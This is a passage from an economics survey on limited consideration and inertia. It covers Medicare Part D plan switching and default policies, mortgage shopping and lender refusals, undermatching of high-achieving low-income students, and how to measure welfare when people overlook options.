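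These people may simply like their plan. Changing plans may also take effort, because they would have to learn which drugs the new plan covers and rearrange their mail-order deliveries. Or they may never look at other plans. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| | They like their plan | Changing is costly | They do not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members with the same tastes, after prices have changed | Choose the same plans as existing members | Choose better-value plans than existing members | Choose better-value plans than existing members |
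| All rival plans get $200 cheaper | Some members leave | Members leave if they gain more than the cost of changing | Hardly anyone leaves |
| Their own plan gets $200 dearer | As many leave as when rivals get cheaper | As many leave as when rivals get cheaper | More leave, because the rise makes them look |
| The default becomes a different plan | They go back to their old plan | It depends on the kind of cost | They stay in the new plan |

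The last row depends on why changing plans is hard. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl distinguish acclimation costs, the trouble of getting used to a new plan, from paperwork costs, the trouble of filling in forms. People facing acclimation costs would go back to the plan they know, while people facing paperwork costs would stay in the new default, as would people who don't look at other plans.

### An employer that made everyone choose again

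*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) uses a change at a large American firm to compare new and existing health plan members. The firm replaced most of its health plans and required all of its roughly 8,000 employees to choose again (Handel, 2014, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*). In later years, anyone who did nothing kept the plan they had.

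A year after the forced choice, the most comprehensive plan became about $2,000 more expensive relative to the other plans. Handel compared employees who joined the firm that year with those who had joined a year earlier. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical in age, income and similar traits. The newer employees were much less likely to choose the most comprehensive plan. If employees had stayed in that plan only because they liked it, both groups should have chosen it at similar rates.

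Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. He mentions two possible causes, the cost of changing plans and not looking at the other options, but does not separate them. New employees had to look at the options and had no old plan to leave, so either cause would make them choose differently from existing employees.

New members of Part D also seem to do better than existing ones, but only slightly. Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton (2017), in *The impact of consumer inattention on insurer pricing*, calculated how much more people in New Jersey paid than they would have in their cheapest plan. In 2009 the average was $372 for people who had just joined and $459 for those who had joined in 2006. Inertia cannot explain most of this extra spending, since people choosing for the first time paid nearly as much extra. Some of it may not be a mistake, because people may be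 willing to pay for a familiar brand or better service.

### What makes people look

Ho and colleagues followed up to 160,000 New Jersey members a year from 2006 to 2009. They checked whether members were more likely to switch after something drew attention to their current plan:

| What happened | Members who switched |
|---|---|
| None of the events below | 4% |
| Unusually high drug spending | 9% |
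| The plan cut its coverage | 11% |
| The premium rose by more than the median increase | 34% |
| A large premium rise and unusually high drug spending | 50% |

At least one of these events had happened to 87% of those who switched, but a price rise would give even an attentive member a reason to leave. The stronger evidence that people had stopped looking is that the researchers found no sign of more switching when the cheapest plan, or the five cheapest on average, became better value. An attentive member would care about that as much as about a price rise.

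Abaluck and Adams-Prassl did find some response to rival plans' premiums, but the decision to switch was almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a member's own plan. Their method uses this kind of asymmetry to measure attention. The two studies disagree about whether people ignore rival plans completely, but both find that people focus much more on their own plan.

Kling and others tested the explanation more directly in a field experiment, which Ho and colleagues describe. Of the Part D members who received personal information about which plans would save them the most, 28% switched, compared with 17% of those who did not. The information did not make a new plan any easier to get used to, so the additional people who switched had probably not known what they could save. The other 72% may not have read the information, or may have decided that the savings were not worth the trouble.

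### How costly is it to change plans?

If everyone compares all the plans every year, only a large cost of switching can explain why so few people do it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated this cost at $1,224 under that assumption, and at $287 when they allowed for people who did not look at other plans.

The second model estimates that only 15% of members looked at any plan besides their own. Since 6.3% of all members switched, about 42% of those who looked must have done so. The cost of changing plans therefore only has to explain why the other 58% of those who looked stayed, rather than why 94% of all members did. Even people who looked considered only about seven of the twelve or so plans available, so some of them may have stayed because they overlooked a better one.

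The researchers also tried to find out what the $287 cost consisted of. They studied people who had received a low-income subsidy, some of whom the government had randomly moved to a different plan. When these people lost the subsidy, they could return to a plan they already knew, which meant doing paperwork but not getting used to a new plan. They returned to their old plans disproportionately often, which suggests that paperwork puts few people off. They were no more likely than others to choose different plans from the same insurer, so lasting brand loyalty probably explains little of the inertia either. However, people who have just lost a subsidy may be more attentive to their insurance than usual.

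Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021), in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, also find that both inattention and switching costs keep people in the same plan. Their model has one stage for whether people pay attention and another for what they choose, linked by "acuity", a person's ability and willingness to choose carefully. Switching costs mattered most for people with low acuity. Getting people to look at their options may therefore not be enough, because some of those who ignore their insurance would also find it hard to switch. In an earlier version of the paper, removing all switching costs from the model reduced overspending only moderately.

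Heiss and his co-authors used exclusion restrictions to separate the two stages. For example, they assumed that age affects how likely people are to look but not what they like. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested these assumptions and rejected them, although models with and without them gave similar estimates of how many people were paying attention.

Ho and colleagues allow for lasting differences in how much people like the main brands, but their model has no separate term for the burden of changing plans. They assume that members who start looking compare every plan on equal terms with their own. If changing plans is a burden, they will mistake some of its effect for inattention.

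### When the default changes

Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues studied low-income Part D members in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (2023). The government assigns these members to a default plan at random if they do not choose one. *Who Makes an Active Choice* (2020), an earlier summary of this research, reports that only 16% chose a plan when they first qualified. After five years, only a third of those with an assigned plan had chosen to leave it. When the government changed people's default for reasons unrelated to their choices, 92% moved to the new plan. In a later version of the study, this figure is 96%.

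If most members had strongly liked their old plan, or had found new plans hard to get used to, many more would have gone back. If paperwork had stopped them, they should still have acted when the stakes were high, but Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that people were almost as passive when the default plan was a bad match for the drugs they needed. Some took fewer drugs as a result. This is the strongest evidence here that people don't look at other plans, because they were assigned plans at random.

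It also seems to conflict with the New Jersey finding that people look at other plans when their own gets worse. The difference may be in how members find out that their plan has become worse. The New Jersey members paid their own premiums, so they could easily notice a price rise. Low-income members pay little or nothing, and may not discover that a plan covers their drugs badly until they are at the pharmacy. The groups also differ in income and health, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

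Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimated that temporary changes in the same person's attention from year to year accounted for two-thirds of the variation in who made an active choice. But some people are consistently more attentive than others. According to a summary of the study on the blog Healthcare Economist, when a plan closed, 25.6% of members who had chosen a plan before made an active choice again, compared with 7.7% of those who had always taken the default.

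### Moving people to cheaper plans

Ben Handel and Jonathan Kolstad proposed a "smart default" in 2015. The government would automatically move people to a cheaper plan, and anyone who objected could go back. Whether this helps depends on why people had stayed. Suppose the cheaper plan would save each of three people $400 a year:

| Cost of getting used to the new plan | Does the person look? | What happens | Gain in the first year |
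|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | No | Stays in the new plan | $300 |
| $600 | Yes | Goes back to the old plan | $0 |
| $600 | No | Stays in the new plan | −$200 |

All three would have kept their old plan without the policy, so their past choices look identical. The policy helps one, does nothing for another and harms the third. Someone who likes the old plan's service enough to pay $600 a year for it would be like the people in the last two rows, except that the loss would recur every year instead of once.

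Abaluck and Adams-Prassl simulated the policy using their estimates for Part D. If everyone compared all the plans, it would achieve nothing, because everyone it moved would go straight back. Once they allowed for people who do not look, the results depended on whom the policy moved:

| | Move everyone to their cheapest plan | Move only people who would save more than the cost of changing |
|---|---|---|
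| Members moved | 89% | 24% |
| Moved members who stay in the new plan | 96% | 95% |
| Average gain per member | $46 | $114 |
| Average gain if the policy makes everyone it moves look, at a cost of $100 in effort | −$101 | $42 |

Moving everyone produces almost no benefit on average because many people would save less than the $287 it costs them to switch. Moving only people who would save at least about $300 avoids most of these losses, and they gain an average of $479. These gains are for one year, so they would be larger if the new plan stayed cheap and people did not have to move again.

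The last row is a deliberately pessimistic case in which a letter about the new plan makes everyone reconsider. Even without counting the effort of looking, moving everyone would leave members an average of $25 worse off, because people who look tend to choose worse plans than the one the policy picked for them. This result depends on how the researchers measure a plan's value. They include only its expected cost, its protection against risk, its quality rating and the cost of changing plans. If people choose a more expensive plan because it works with a pharmacy they trust, the simulation treats their choice as a mistake.

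The simulation also assumes that insurers would not respond to the new defaults. An insurer might cut its price to become the default, then save money by answering fewer phone calls. The researchers tried limiting the defaults to plans with quality ratings in the top quarter. This slightly reduced the benefits, because those plans cost more.

### What happens to prices

Inertia also affects what everyone pays. If few customers notice rivals' prices, an insurer can raise its price without losing many of them and has little reason to lower it. Ho and colleagues found that Part D plans with larger market shares raised their premiums faster, as this reasoning predicts. In their simulation of a market where everyone paid attention and insurers adjusted their premiums, the average member saved $1,050 over three years and the government saved $1.3 billion nationally. These figures are probably too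 high if changing plans is difficult, because some attentive members would stay even when their premium rose.

In Handel's simulation, by contrast, reducing inertia by 75% at the firm he studied left employees worse off by 8% of the average premium, or more than $100 per family per year. The cause was adverse selection, in which comprehensive plans attract sicker people and so become more expensive. Suppose such a plan covers 50 healthy people who cost $2,000 each and 50 sick people who cost $10,000 each. It has to charge an average of $6,000. If half of the healthy people notice that they would be better off elsewhere and leave, the average cost rises to $7,333, which drives out more of the remaining healthy people.

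The results differ partly because pricing worked differently in the two markets. At Handel's firm, each plan's premium followed its average cost in the previous year, so attentive employees could not push down an insurer's profit margin, but they could make comprehensive cover unaffordable by leaving it. Ho and her co-authors modelled insurers that choose their own margins, in a market where the government pays plans more for sicker members and tightly regulates the basic cover. Handel recommends that regulators who want people to choose more actively also pay plans more for sicker members and increase subsidies for comprehensive cover.

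## Why do many borrowers ask one lender, and many able poor students skip selective colleges?

A Medicare member can join any drug plan sold in her area, but a homebuyer has to apply for a mortgage and a student has to apply to a college, and either can be turned down. Their choice set is the list of places where they applied and were accepted. If a better option is missing from it, the person may have been refused, or she may never have applied, perhaps because she expected a refusal.

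A student who weighs up an application will send it if

believed chance of acceptance × value of a place > cost of applying

Here, the value of a place means how much more it is worth to the student than her next-best option. Suppose applying costs her $100 in fees and effort. If she is sure of getting in, she applies whenever the place is worth more than $100. If she thinks her chance is 5%, it has to be worth more than $2,000. An analyst who sees that she did not apply, and assumes she could count on a place, will conclude that it is worth less than $100 to her, when it could be worth almost $2,000. She acts on the chance she believes she has, though her true chance may be much better than 5%.

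There are five common explanations for why a person doesn't apply to other lenders or to a selective college. She may prefer her own bank or a college near home. She may not know that other lenders charge less, or that a selective college would give her a large grant. She may think finding out isn't worth the effort. She may expect to be rejected. Or she may be unable to afford the application fee, the tuition or the move.

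### How many lenders do borrowers ask?

The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *National Survey of Mortgage Originations* samples about 6,000 new US mortgages each quarter. *Paying Too Much?* (Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo, 2024) reports the survey's results for mortgages taken out between 2013 and 2020. Half of borrowers had seriously considered only one lender, and 3% had considered more than three. Yet 95% were satisfied that they had got the lowest rate they could qualify for.

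Other official figures depend on whether borrowers are asked about comparing lenders or applying to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Know Before You Owe mortgage shopping study* cites surveys in which more than 30% of borrowers said they had not compared lenders and more than 75% had applied to only one. Many people evidently look at two or three lenders and then apply to one.

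The national survey samples new mortgages, so it leaves out everyone whom all lenders refused. Borrowers who are in the survey may also not count a lender that turned them down as one they considered, as Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Searching for Approval*. They report that more than half of those who had applied to five or more lenders or brokers said they had seriously considered four or fewer. (This is a different Agarwal from the one who studied dialysis clinics.)

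### What does asking one lender cost?

Bhutta and his co-authors analysed nearly 3 million mortgage rates that American borrowers agreed between 2015 and 2019. They compared people with similar credit scores, similar loans and the same upfront payments, in the same city on the same day. Among them, a borrower at the 90th percentile of rates paid 0.55 percentage points more than one at the 10th. On a $250,000 loan, that is about $80 a month, or $6,250 if paid at the start. The spread seems to have lasted. National Mortgage News' *Borrowers could save $100 per month by loan shopping* reports a study of 2021 loans that found a typical gap of about half a percentage point.

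Bhutta and colleagues calculated how much each borrower could expect to save by getting one more quote from a lender picked at random, which a wide spread in rates doesn't show. They could do this for 67,537 loans in 20 cities because they also knew what other lenders could have offered that day. Suppose five lenders charge 6.0%, 6.1%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.5%, and a borrower has agreed to 6.4%. The other four would save her 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 percentage points, so her expected gain is 0.225 percentage points.

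The average expected gain in the data was 0.18 points, or about $26 a month on a $250,000 loan. It was 0.28 points for borrowers with government-insured loans, who tend to have lower incomes and credit scores, and only 0.04 for those with very large loans, who tend to be rich. The offers already reflected differences in credit risk. They also seem to have been genuine, because 5.3% of borrowers got a rate in the cheapest 5% of offers.

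The CFPB study estimates that not shopping around costs about $300 a year. *No Shopping in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a preliminary presentation by two of the agency's economists (Alexandrov and Koulayev, 2016), similarly estimated that borrowers would save $292 a year by moving from the lender they chose to the cheapest one in the data. Only 4% had picked the cheapest. *CFPB Suggests Lenders are Making Billions Because Borrowers Aren’t Effectively Shopping* (Ivey, 2017) reported a later estimate of $13.0 billion a year in total, which is about $292 multiplied by the 45 million households that had a mortgage.

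The total is hard to interpret because lenders would change their rates if borrowers shopped around more. Alexandrov and Koulayev simulated a market in which a fifth of borrowers made one more enquiry. The average saving was $83 per loan per year, but only $9 came from borrowers finding better deals at existing rates. The rest came from lenders cutting rates for everyone, so even a borrower who is happy with her bank can lose money when others don't shop around.

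### Taste, ignorance or effort?

Borrowers might pay more because they get something in return. *Search Frictions and Market Power in Negotiated Price Markets* (Allen et al., 2019) studies Canadian mortgages and distinguishes the cost of searching from the advantage of staying with the same bank. A customer may find it easier to deal with a bank that already holds her accounts, or get a better price on related products. But because her bank quotes first, it can also offer a high rate to customers it thinks are unlikely to look further. Both explanations predict that people borrow from their own bank.

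Loyalty explains less of the American spread. Most of the lenders in Bhutta and colleagues' data offer only mortgages, so they have no current accounts to bundle with a loan. The researchers also found no sign in survey data that people who paid more got better service. Much of the spread occurs within a single lender. Among similar borrowers at the same branch in the same month, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was still 0.31 percentage points. A preference for that branch can't explain why two of its customers paid different rates. It is more likely that one of them negotiated. For the one who didn't, the missing option may have been a lower rate from the same lender.

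The evidence for ignorance is better. In Alexandrov and Koulayev's model, 60% of borrowers believe that all lenders charge about the same. Few lenders are widely known. In the marketing survey that Alexandrov and Koulayev used, awareness was 38% for Wells Fargo, then the largest lender, and no more than 14% for any other. Woodward and Hall (2012) studied mortgage brokers' fees and concluded that borrowers lost at least $1,000 by getting quotes from too few brokers. Borrowers who paid their broker partly in cash and partly through a commission from the lender paid twice as much as similar borrowers who paid no cash, which suggests that many were confused about the total.

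Bhutta and colleagues found that borrowers got better deals when interest rates were high. A rise of one percentage point in the yield on ten-year government bonds reduced the expected gain from another quote by about 0.05 points. Part of the reason is that high rates force some borrowers to find a cheaper loan to qualify at all, but the pattern also held for people with modest debts. If searching were just a fixed amount of trouble, people should search whenever the same sum is at stake, whatever the interest rate. The researchers suggest that when rates are low, people feel they already have a good deal and stop looking.

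Car loans give a cleaner test of effort. Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer, in *Real Effects of Search Frictions in Consumer Credit Markets*, use the fact that many lenders charge sharply higher rates below certain credit scores, and that these cutoffs differ between lenders. Suppose one lender charges 5% to people who score 700 or more and 6.5% to everyone else, while a lender across town charges the same two rates but has its cutoff at 680. Someone who scores 699 would save 1.5 percentage points by crossing town, while someone who scores 701 would save nothing, although the two are almost equally risky and probably want similar cars.

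The researchers found that people just below a cutoff were more likely to accept the worse loan where there were few other lenders nearby. A general liking for one's own lender would not explain this difference between areas. People just below the cutoff also borrowed less and bought cheaper cars, so the difficulty of searching for a loan affected their choice of car as well as the price of the loan. An analyst who looked only at car sales might conclude that these buyers didn't want a better car.

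### When the lender can refuse

None of this accounts for a borrower who accepts an expensive loan because she doubts that another lender would approve her. Suppose half of lenders charge 6% and half charge 6.5%, and a borrower has been offered 6.5%. One more enquiry has a 50% chance of saving her half a point, so it is worth 0.25 points on average if lenders always approve her, but only 0.125 points if they refuse her half the time. If she would pay up to 0.2 points to avoid another enquiry, she should ask again in the first case and accept the 6.5% in the second.

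An analyst who ignores refusals will infer from her acceptance that asking costs her more than 0.25 points. In general, as Agarwal and colleagues show, a borrower with a chance p of approval behaves like someone who is always approved but whose search cost is 1/p times as high. The analyst can't tell the two apart from loan prices alone. People with poor credit or low incomes, and members of minorities whom lenders discriminate against, may therefore look naive when they are responding sensibly to the risk of refusal.

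Agarwal and his co-authors tested this on 1.3 million US mortgages from 2001 to 2011. They measured search by counting how often lenders had checked each borrower's credit record in the 45 days before the application. If people search only to find better prices, those who search more should pay less. Average rates fell between one check and three, but then rose. Many checks can mean that a borrower is comparing offers or that lenders keep turning her down. Borrowers with five checks were about 49% more likely to default in a given year than similar borrowers with one.

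Among borrowers whom lenders almost never refused (average approval rate 98.5%), interest rates fell steadily with every extra check. This supports the idea that refusals cause the upturn in the full sample. It is not conclusive, because these were also the safest borrowers. If lenders were charging more for risks that the researchers could not see, they would have done so less in this group.

The researchers' estimate of the search cost is less convincing. They put it at 0.30 percentage points per enquiry, or about $1,800 over five years on an average loan, and found that ignoring refusals would have halved it. (The error is in the opposite direction here because they used data on searches as well as prices. In a model without refusals, a large number of searches implies that searching is easy.) But they also estimated that lenders approve 27% of borrowers almost every time and the other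 73% only 19% of the time. Someone in the second group would need about five applications to get a loan, and overall only a quarter of applications would succeed, whereas official lending records show that lenders reject just 20% to 30%.

Bhutta and colleagues accept that fear of refusal may explain some overpayment, but point out that many well-qualified borrowers overpay too. In the years they studied, government-backed agencies set most of the lending standards, so a borrower approved by one lender could usually have got a loan from another. Borrowers who don't know this may stay with the first lender simply because they wrongly believe that nobody else would accept them.

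Refusals also affect people who are never refused, because every lender can charge borrowers more if they are afraid to look elsewhere. In a simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, half of the lenders in an area rejected members of one group twice as often as the other lenders did. The group's average rate rose by 0.29 points, and part of that increase came from lenders that did not discriminate.

### Able students who never apply

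Hoxby and Avery (2013), in *The Missing "One-Offs"*, compared where high-achieving American students from the poorest and richest quarters of families apply to college. High achievers had test scores in the top 10% and average grades of at least A minus. Those from rich families usually apply to several colleges where the typical student has scores like theirs, plus a few that are harder or easier to get into. Only 8% of the poor high achievers applied this way, and another 53% applied to no college that matched their scores. Researchers call it undermatching when a student goes to a less selective college than her record would allow.

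Selective colleges have high published prices, but they give large grants to poor students. Hoxby and Avery found that selective colleges would typically have cost these students less than the colleges they applied to instead. So money can't be the whole explanation, unless the students did not know about the grants or did not expect to get them.

Rejection by colleges does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Poor high achievers who applied to selective colleges got in and graduated at high rates. As with the travel agent's luxury hotel, those who applied may have been unusually suited to these colleges. But Hoxby and Avery found that the students who did not apply were no more disadvantaged than those who did. The two groups differed mainly in where they lived. Those who did not apply tended to come from smaller school districts with few other high achievers, and were unlikely to meet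 a teacher who had been to a selective college. Dillon and Smith (2017), in *Determinants of the Match between Student Ability and College Quality*, likewise concluded that most mismatches come from students' decisions about where to apply and enrol, not from colleges' decisions about whom to admit.

Students may still expect to be rejected by colleges that would admit them. Texas guarantees places at its public universities to students near the top of their high-school class, so these students know before applying that they will get in. Cortes and Lincove (2019) found in *Match or Mismatch?* that this certainty encouraged well-prepared students from poor families to aim for more demanding universities.

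### Telling students what they could get

If able poor students skip selective colleges because they lack information, mailing it to them might solve the problem. Hoxby and Turner (2013), in *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, tested this by sending packs to a random sample of these students across the country. Each pack cost about $6 and contained advice on how to apply, examples of what colleges cost after grants, and vouchers that waived application fees. Students who were sent the packs applied to more colleges and got into more. The proportion who enrolled at a college that matched their academic record rose by about 5 percentage points. Many did not remember seeing the pack, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

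The packs included fee waivers, which reduced the cost of applying, and advice, which may have made students more confident of getting in. The experiment therefore does not show that lack of awareness was the only obstacle, but it does show that at least some students had not been avoiding selective colleges because they disliked them.

The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, later ran a similar campaign on a much larger scale. Gurantz, Howell and colleagues (2021) evaluated it in *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges*. It covered more than 785,000 students from low- and middle-income families with test scores in the top half, and who received the material was again decided at random. This time the material produced no overall change in where students enrolled. The sample was large enough that an effect of 5 percentage points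 would have been detected.

The difference could have several causes. The later campaign included many students with lower scores, who had less to gain from applying to selective colleges. By then, colleges also had to provide calculators on their websites to estimate the price after grants, so students who got no letter may have been better informed than before. Students could also easily ignore a letter from an organisation that already sent them a lot of mail. If they read the material, their obstacle was probably something other than a lack of general information. Otherwise, we can infer little from the result about what they would do if they knew more.

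### A promise of free tuition

In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of promising free tuition at the University of Michigan. The university wrote to high-achieving students from poor families at randomly chosen schools in the state, early in their last year, and promised them four years free of tuition and fees if they applied and got in, with no financial-aid forms to fill in. The study covered about 4,000 students, including those at comparison schools who did not receive the promise. Of the students who received it, 68% applied to the university and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% of those who did not. Most of the additional students who enrolled would otherwise have gone to a less selective college or none.

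On average, the promise was worth no more than the grants these students could already have expected if they got in. The letter changed what they knew about the price and when they knew it. Students in Michigan had surely heard of the state's best-known university, so a survey asking which colleges they had heard of would not have revealed the problem.

Of every 100 students who received the promise, 42 applied because of it and 15 enrolled because of it, assuming that it discouraged no one. So 36% of the additional applicants enrolled, compared with 46% of those who would have applied anyway. The gap is small enough to suggest that many able students had been missing from the usual applicant pool, although the additional applicants may have been less keen or less likely to get in.

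Uncertainty about the price should not, by itself, stop a student from applying. Suppose a local college would cost her $7,000 a year, and she thinks Michigan is equally likely to cost nothing or $15,000. She can apply, find out the price, and still choose the local college if Michigan would cost $15,000. For a $75 fee and a few evenings' work, she gets an even chance of saving $7,000 a year. If she doesn't apply, perhaps she thinks the chance of free tuition is tiny, keeps putting off the forms, or doesn't want to get attached to a college she may have to give up. Dynarski and her co-authors suggest that uncertainty matters so much because it combines with a tendency to put off effort and a strong dislike of losses.

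In a later experiment, Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2023, *The Power of Certainty*) compared two offers of free tuition. An unconditional promise again substantially raised applications and enrolment. Telling students that tuition would be free if they proved their family's need had a much smaller effect on applications and none on enrolment. Both groups learned that they might pay nothing, so that news alone was not enough to raise enrolment. However, the second offer left students with both more paperwork and more doubt, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

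| Experiment | Students | What they were offered | Effect on enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxby and Turner | High achievers with low incomes, across the US | Advice, prices after grants, fee waivers | About 5 points more at colleges matching their record |
| Gurantz and colleagues | Over 785,000 with low or middle incomes and scores in the top half | Similar information | No overall change |
| Dynarski and colleagues | About 4,000 high achievers with low incomes in Michigan | Free tuition if admitted, with no aid forms | From 12% to 27% at the University of Michigan |
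| Burland and colleagues, conditional offer | Students with low incomes in Michigan | Free tuition if admitted and able to prove need | No effect at the University of Michigan |

The results suggest that doubts about cost, and the trouble of resolving them, are a bigger obstacle than not knowing that selective colleges exist or give grants. But a student could also take the personal letter as a sign that the university wanted her, which may have reduced her fear of rejection or made her like the place more. The promise therefore isn't a clean consideration shifter, and an analyst could not use it to infer how much students had liked Michigan before the letter came.

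### Staying near home

Some undermatching may need no remedy. A student may want to live with her family, look after a younger brother, keep a job, stay close to her friends or take a course that the selective college doesn't teach. Test scores don't measure any of this, so a researcher who matches students to colleges by score will count her as undermatched even if she compared every option and chose well.

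The Michigan experiment gives a rough idea of how common such preferences could be. Nearly a third of the students did not apply even when offered free tuition. Some of them may have wanted to go somewhere else, but others may not have read the letter or may have doubted they would get in. The 15% who enrolled because of the promise can't have been firmly set on staying at home, because the letter did not change how far away the campus was.

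Money and taste are also hard to separate here. A student who lives with her parents saves on rent and food, which free tuition doesn't cover. If she would move away once someone paid her rent, she stayed at home because of the cost. Otherwise, she stayed because she prefers it or because her family depends on her in ways that a grant can't replace.

Choice data can make students look more attached to home than they are. Suppose half of students would apply to a college of a given type if they considered it, regardless of distance, but 80% consider the one nearby and only 40% consider the one 300 miles away. Then 40% will apply to the nearby college and 20% to the distant one. An analyst who assumes that everyone considered both will conclude that distance halves a college's appeal, even though it has no effect on appeal in this example. Distance was the taste shifter in the study of dialysis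 clinics, but it is a poor one for college applicants, because they are also less likely to know anyone who went to a distant college and so may not consider it.

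## How is welfare measured when some options were never considered?

Suppose a woman buys product B, which is worth $6 more to her than it costs. She has never heard of product A, which would be worth $10 more to her than it costs. She would gain $4 if she learned about A and bought it instead. An analyst who assumes full consideration would conclude that she rejected A and would gain nothing from hearing about it. The same analyst can still be right about how price changes affect her. If B's price rises by $1, she loses $1 whether she rejected A or had never heard of it, and if A's price rises, she loses nothing in either case.

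Economists usually measure welfare losses by compensating variation, the payment that would return a person to the utility she had before a change. For a gain, compensating variation is the most she would pay for the change.

### What a price rise costs

In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin prove that if prices do not affect which options people consider, an analyst can recover the whole distribution of compensating variation from demand alone. This requires knowing how the options' shares vary with prices and incomes, but not what anyone considered. The result allows tastes to differ between people in any way and to be related to what people consider.

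In the simplest case, only one price changes. Suppose A's price rises by $10, and we want to know how many people would need more than $4 to make up for it. Imagine instead that A's price rises by only $4 and everyone receives $4. A's buyers can still buy A and be as well off as before, but every other option now leaves them $4 better off. If a buyer still picks A, no other option with an extra $4 is as good as what she had, so $4 would not compensate her for the full $10 rise. If she switches, $4 is enough. She compares only the options she considers, but the analyst doesn't need to know what they are, only whether she still buys A.

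The share of people who need more than $a is therefore A's share when its price and everyone's income are both $a higher. Adding up these shares over the whole price rise, d, gives the average cost per person:

average cost = ∫ s_A(p_A + a, y + a) da, for a from 0 to d

Suppose there are no income effects, and a $10 rise in the price of option A steadily lowers its share from 40% to 30%. The share averages 35% over the rise, so consumers lose an average of $3.50 each. The 60% who were not buying A lose nothing, the 30% who keep buying it lose $10, and the 10% who stop buying it lose $5 on average. This average loss is the same whether everyone considered A and 40% liked it best, or only half considered it and 80% of them liked it best.

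Bhattacharya and Martin explain this by constructing, for any model of this kind, a full-consideration model in which people dislike the options they overlooked in the original model so much that they would never choose them. Everyone makes the same choices at every price and needs the same compensation as in the original model.

Even an analyst who has estimated tastes correctly may be unable to calculate welfare if she does not know the choice sets, a warning by Crawford and colleagues that Bhattacharya and Martin take up. In the earlier one-product example, 73% of shoppers who consider A buy it. A 10p price rise costs the average shopper about 7.2p if everyone considers A, but only 3.6p if half do. With sufficient sets, the analyst could estimate the tastes but not tell which figure is right. A's share of all shoppers, which falls from 36.6% to 35.5%, shows that it is 3.6p.

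The price data have to cover the whole range between the old and new prices. If there are income effects, the analyst also needs to know how demand changes with income. Both requirements also apply under full consideration.

The method also works when several prices change. Bhattacharya and Martin illustrate this with the US tax credits for clean vehicles, which ended for vehicles acquired after September 2025. Suppose the price of one car rises by $3,750 and that of another by $7,500. To find the share of buyers for whom $5,000 would be enough compensation, the analyst adds $3,750 to the first car's original price, $5,000 to the second's and $5,000 to everyone's income. The answer is the share who would then choose anything except the second car.

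### When a price rise changes what people consider

The theorem requires people to keep the same shortlist when prices change. This is plausible for a family that has visited a few private schools and would not start visiting others because one of them raised its fees. It is less plausible for online shoppers who filter out everything above a certain price.

If consideration sets can only shrink as prices rise, the formula gives a minimum cost. In the example, the average cost is at least $3.50 but could be much more. Suppose half of the people who left A did so only because its new price put it above their filter, and each of them had valued it at $100 more than its old price. The average cost would then be about $8.25, with the same sales.

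If at most 5% of people stop considering A, at least 95% lose no more than $10. The other 5% could lose any amount, so the average loss still has no upper limit. Bhattacharya and Martin show that the average loss can be unlimited even if the analyst knows demand at every relevant price and exactly how many people stopped considering an option.

Surveys before and after the price rise could supply the 5% figure, even if they sampled different people. If the proportions of people considering each of three cars fall by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, between 4% and 9% of people have stopped considering at least one of them.

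These limits do not apply when a price rise makes people look at more options, as happened in Medicare Part D. A member whose premium rises by $100 might start looking and find an equally good plan that costs $300 less than her old one did. She is better off, apart from the trouble of changing plans, but the formula gives her a loss of up to $100.

### What awareness is worth

Allen reaches a similar conclusion about prices in a narrower model, in which each option's utility is a measured part plus a hidden part. As long as prices vary only within limits, limited and full consideration can fit the same data, and both imply the same change in average utility when prices change. (Bhattacharya and Martin point out that a change in average utility does not generally translate into money if a dollar is worth more to some people than to others.)

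Suppose A is the option in the earlier example whose share never exceeds 70%, so up to 30% of people may be overlooking it. Under full consideration, making everyone consider A would change nothing, because everyone already does. Allen shows that if consideration is limited, the gain in welfare could be anything from zero to infinity. The people who overlooked A might be indifferent to it or might value it enormously, and we couldn't tell which from their purchases. Allen compares the problem to valuing a product that does not exist yet.

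An analyst can get a figure by assuming that people who overlook A have the same tastes as people who consider it. In the one-product example, where £1 is worth one unit of utility and A's utility is 1, the logit formula for the value of being able to buy A is

ln(1 + exp(1)) = 1.31

Each shopper who learns of A therefore gains £1.31 on average. Since half of shoppers do not know about it, telling everyone would be worth about 66p per shopper. This estimate is too high if people overlook A because they have little interest in products like it.

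It is safer to observe what people do once they know. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that the share of people who would pay at least $b for access to a new option equals the share who would buy it if it cost $b more. The analyst needs sales from after the option was added, because earlier sales contain no information about how much people like it. (If a firm withdraws a product, by contrast, the analyst can work out the loss from earlier demand.)

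The same reasoning applies to the notice that A's maker mailed to a random half of households. Suppose the maker also varied A's price at random:

| A's price | Buy A without the notice | Buy A with the notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| $5 more | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| $10 more | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

If the notice only informs people, the last column shows the share of all households that learned of A from the notice and would buy it at that price. If this share falls steadily, it averages 10% over the $10 range, so the notice is worth 10% of $10, or $1, per household. If the notice informed 40 of every 100 households, those 40 gained an average of $2.50 each. Had the maker stopped at $5 more, a tenth of households would still have been buying A because of the notice, so the analyst would know only that it was worth at least 75 cents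 per household.

### Options that people cannot afford

A family that could pay $4,000 for a private school but uses a free one values the private school at less than $4,000. A voucher that makes the school free is therefore worth less than $4,000 to them. If they could not raise the money, we learn nothing from their choice about how much they value the school.

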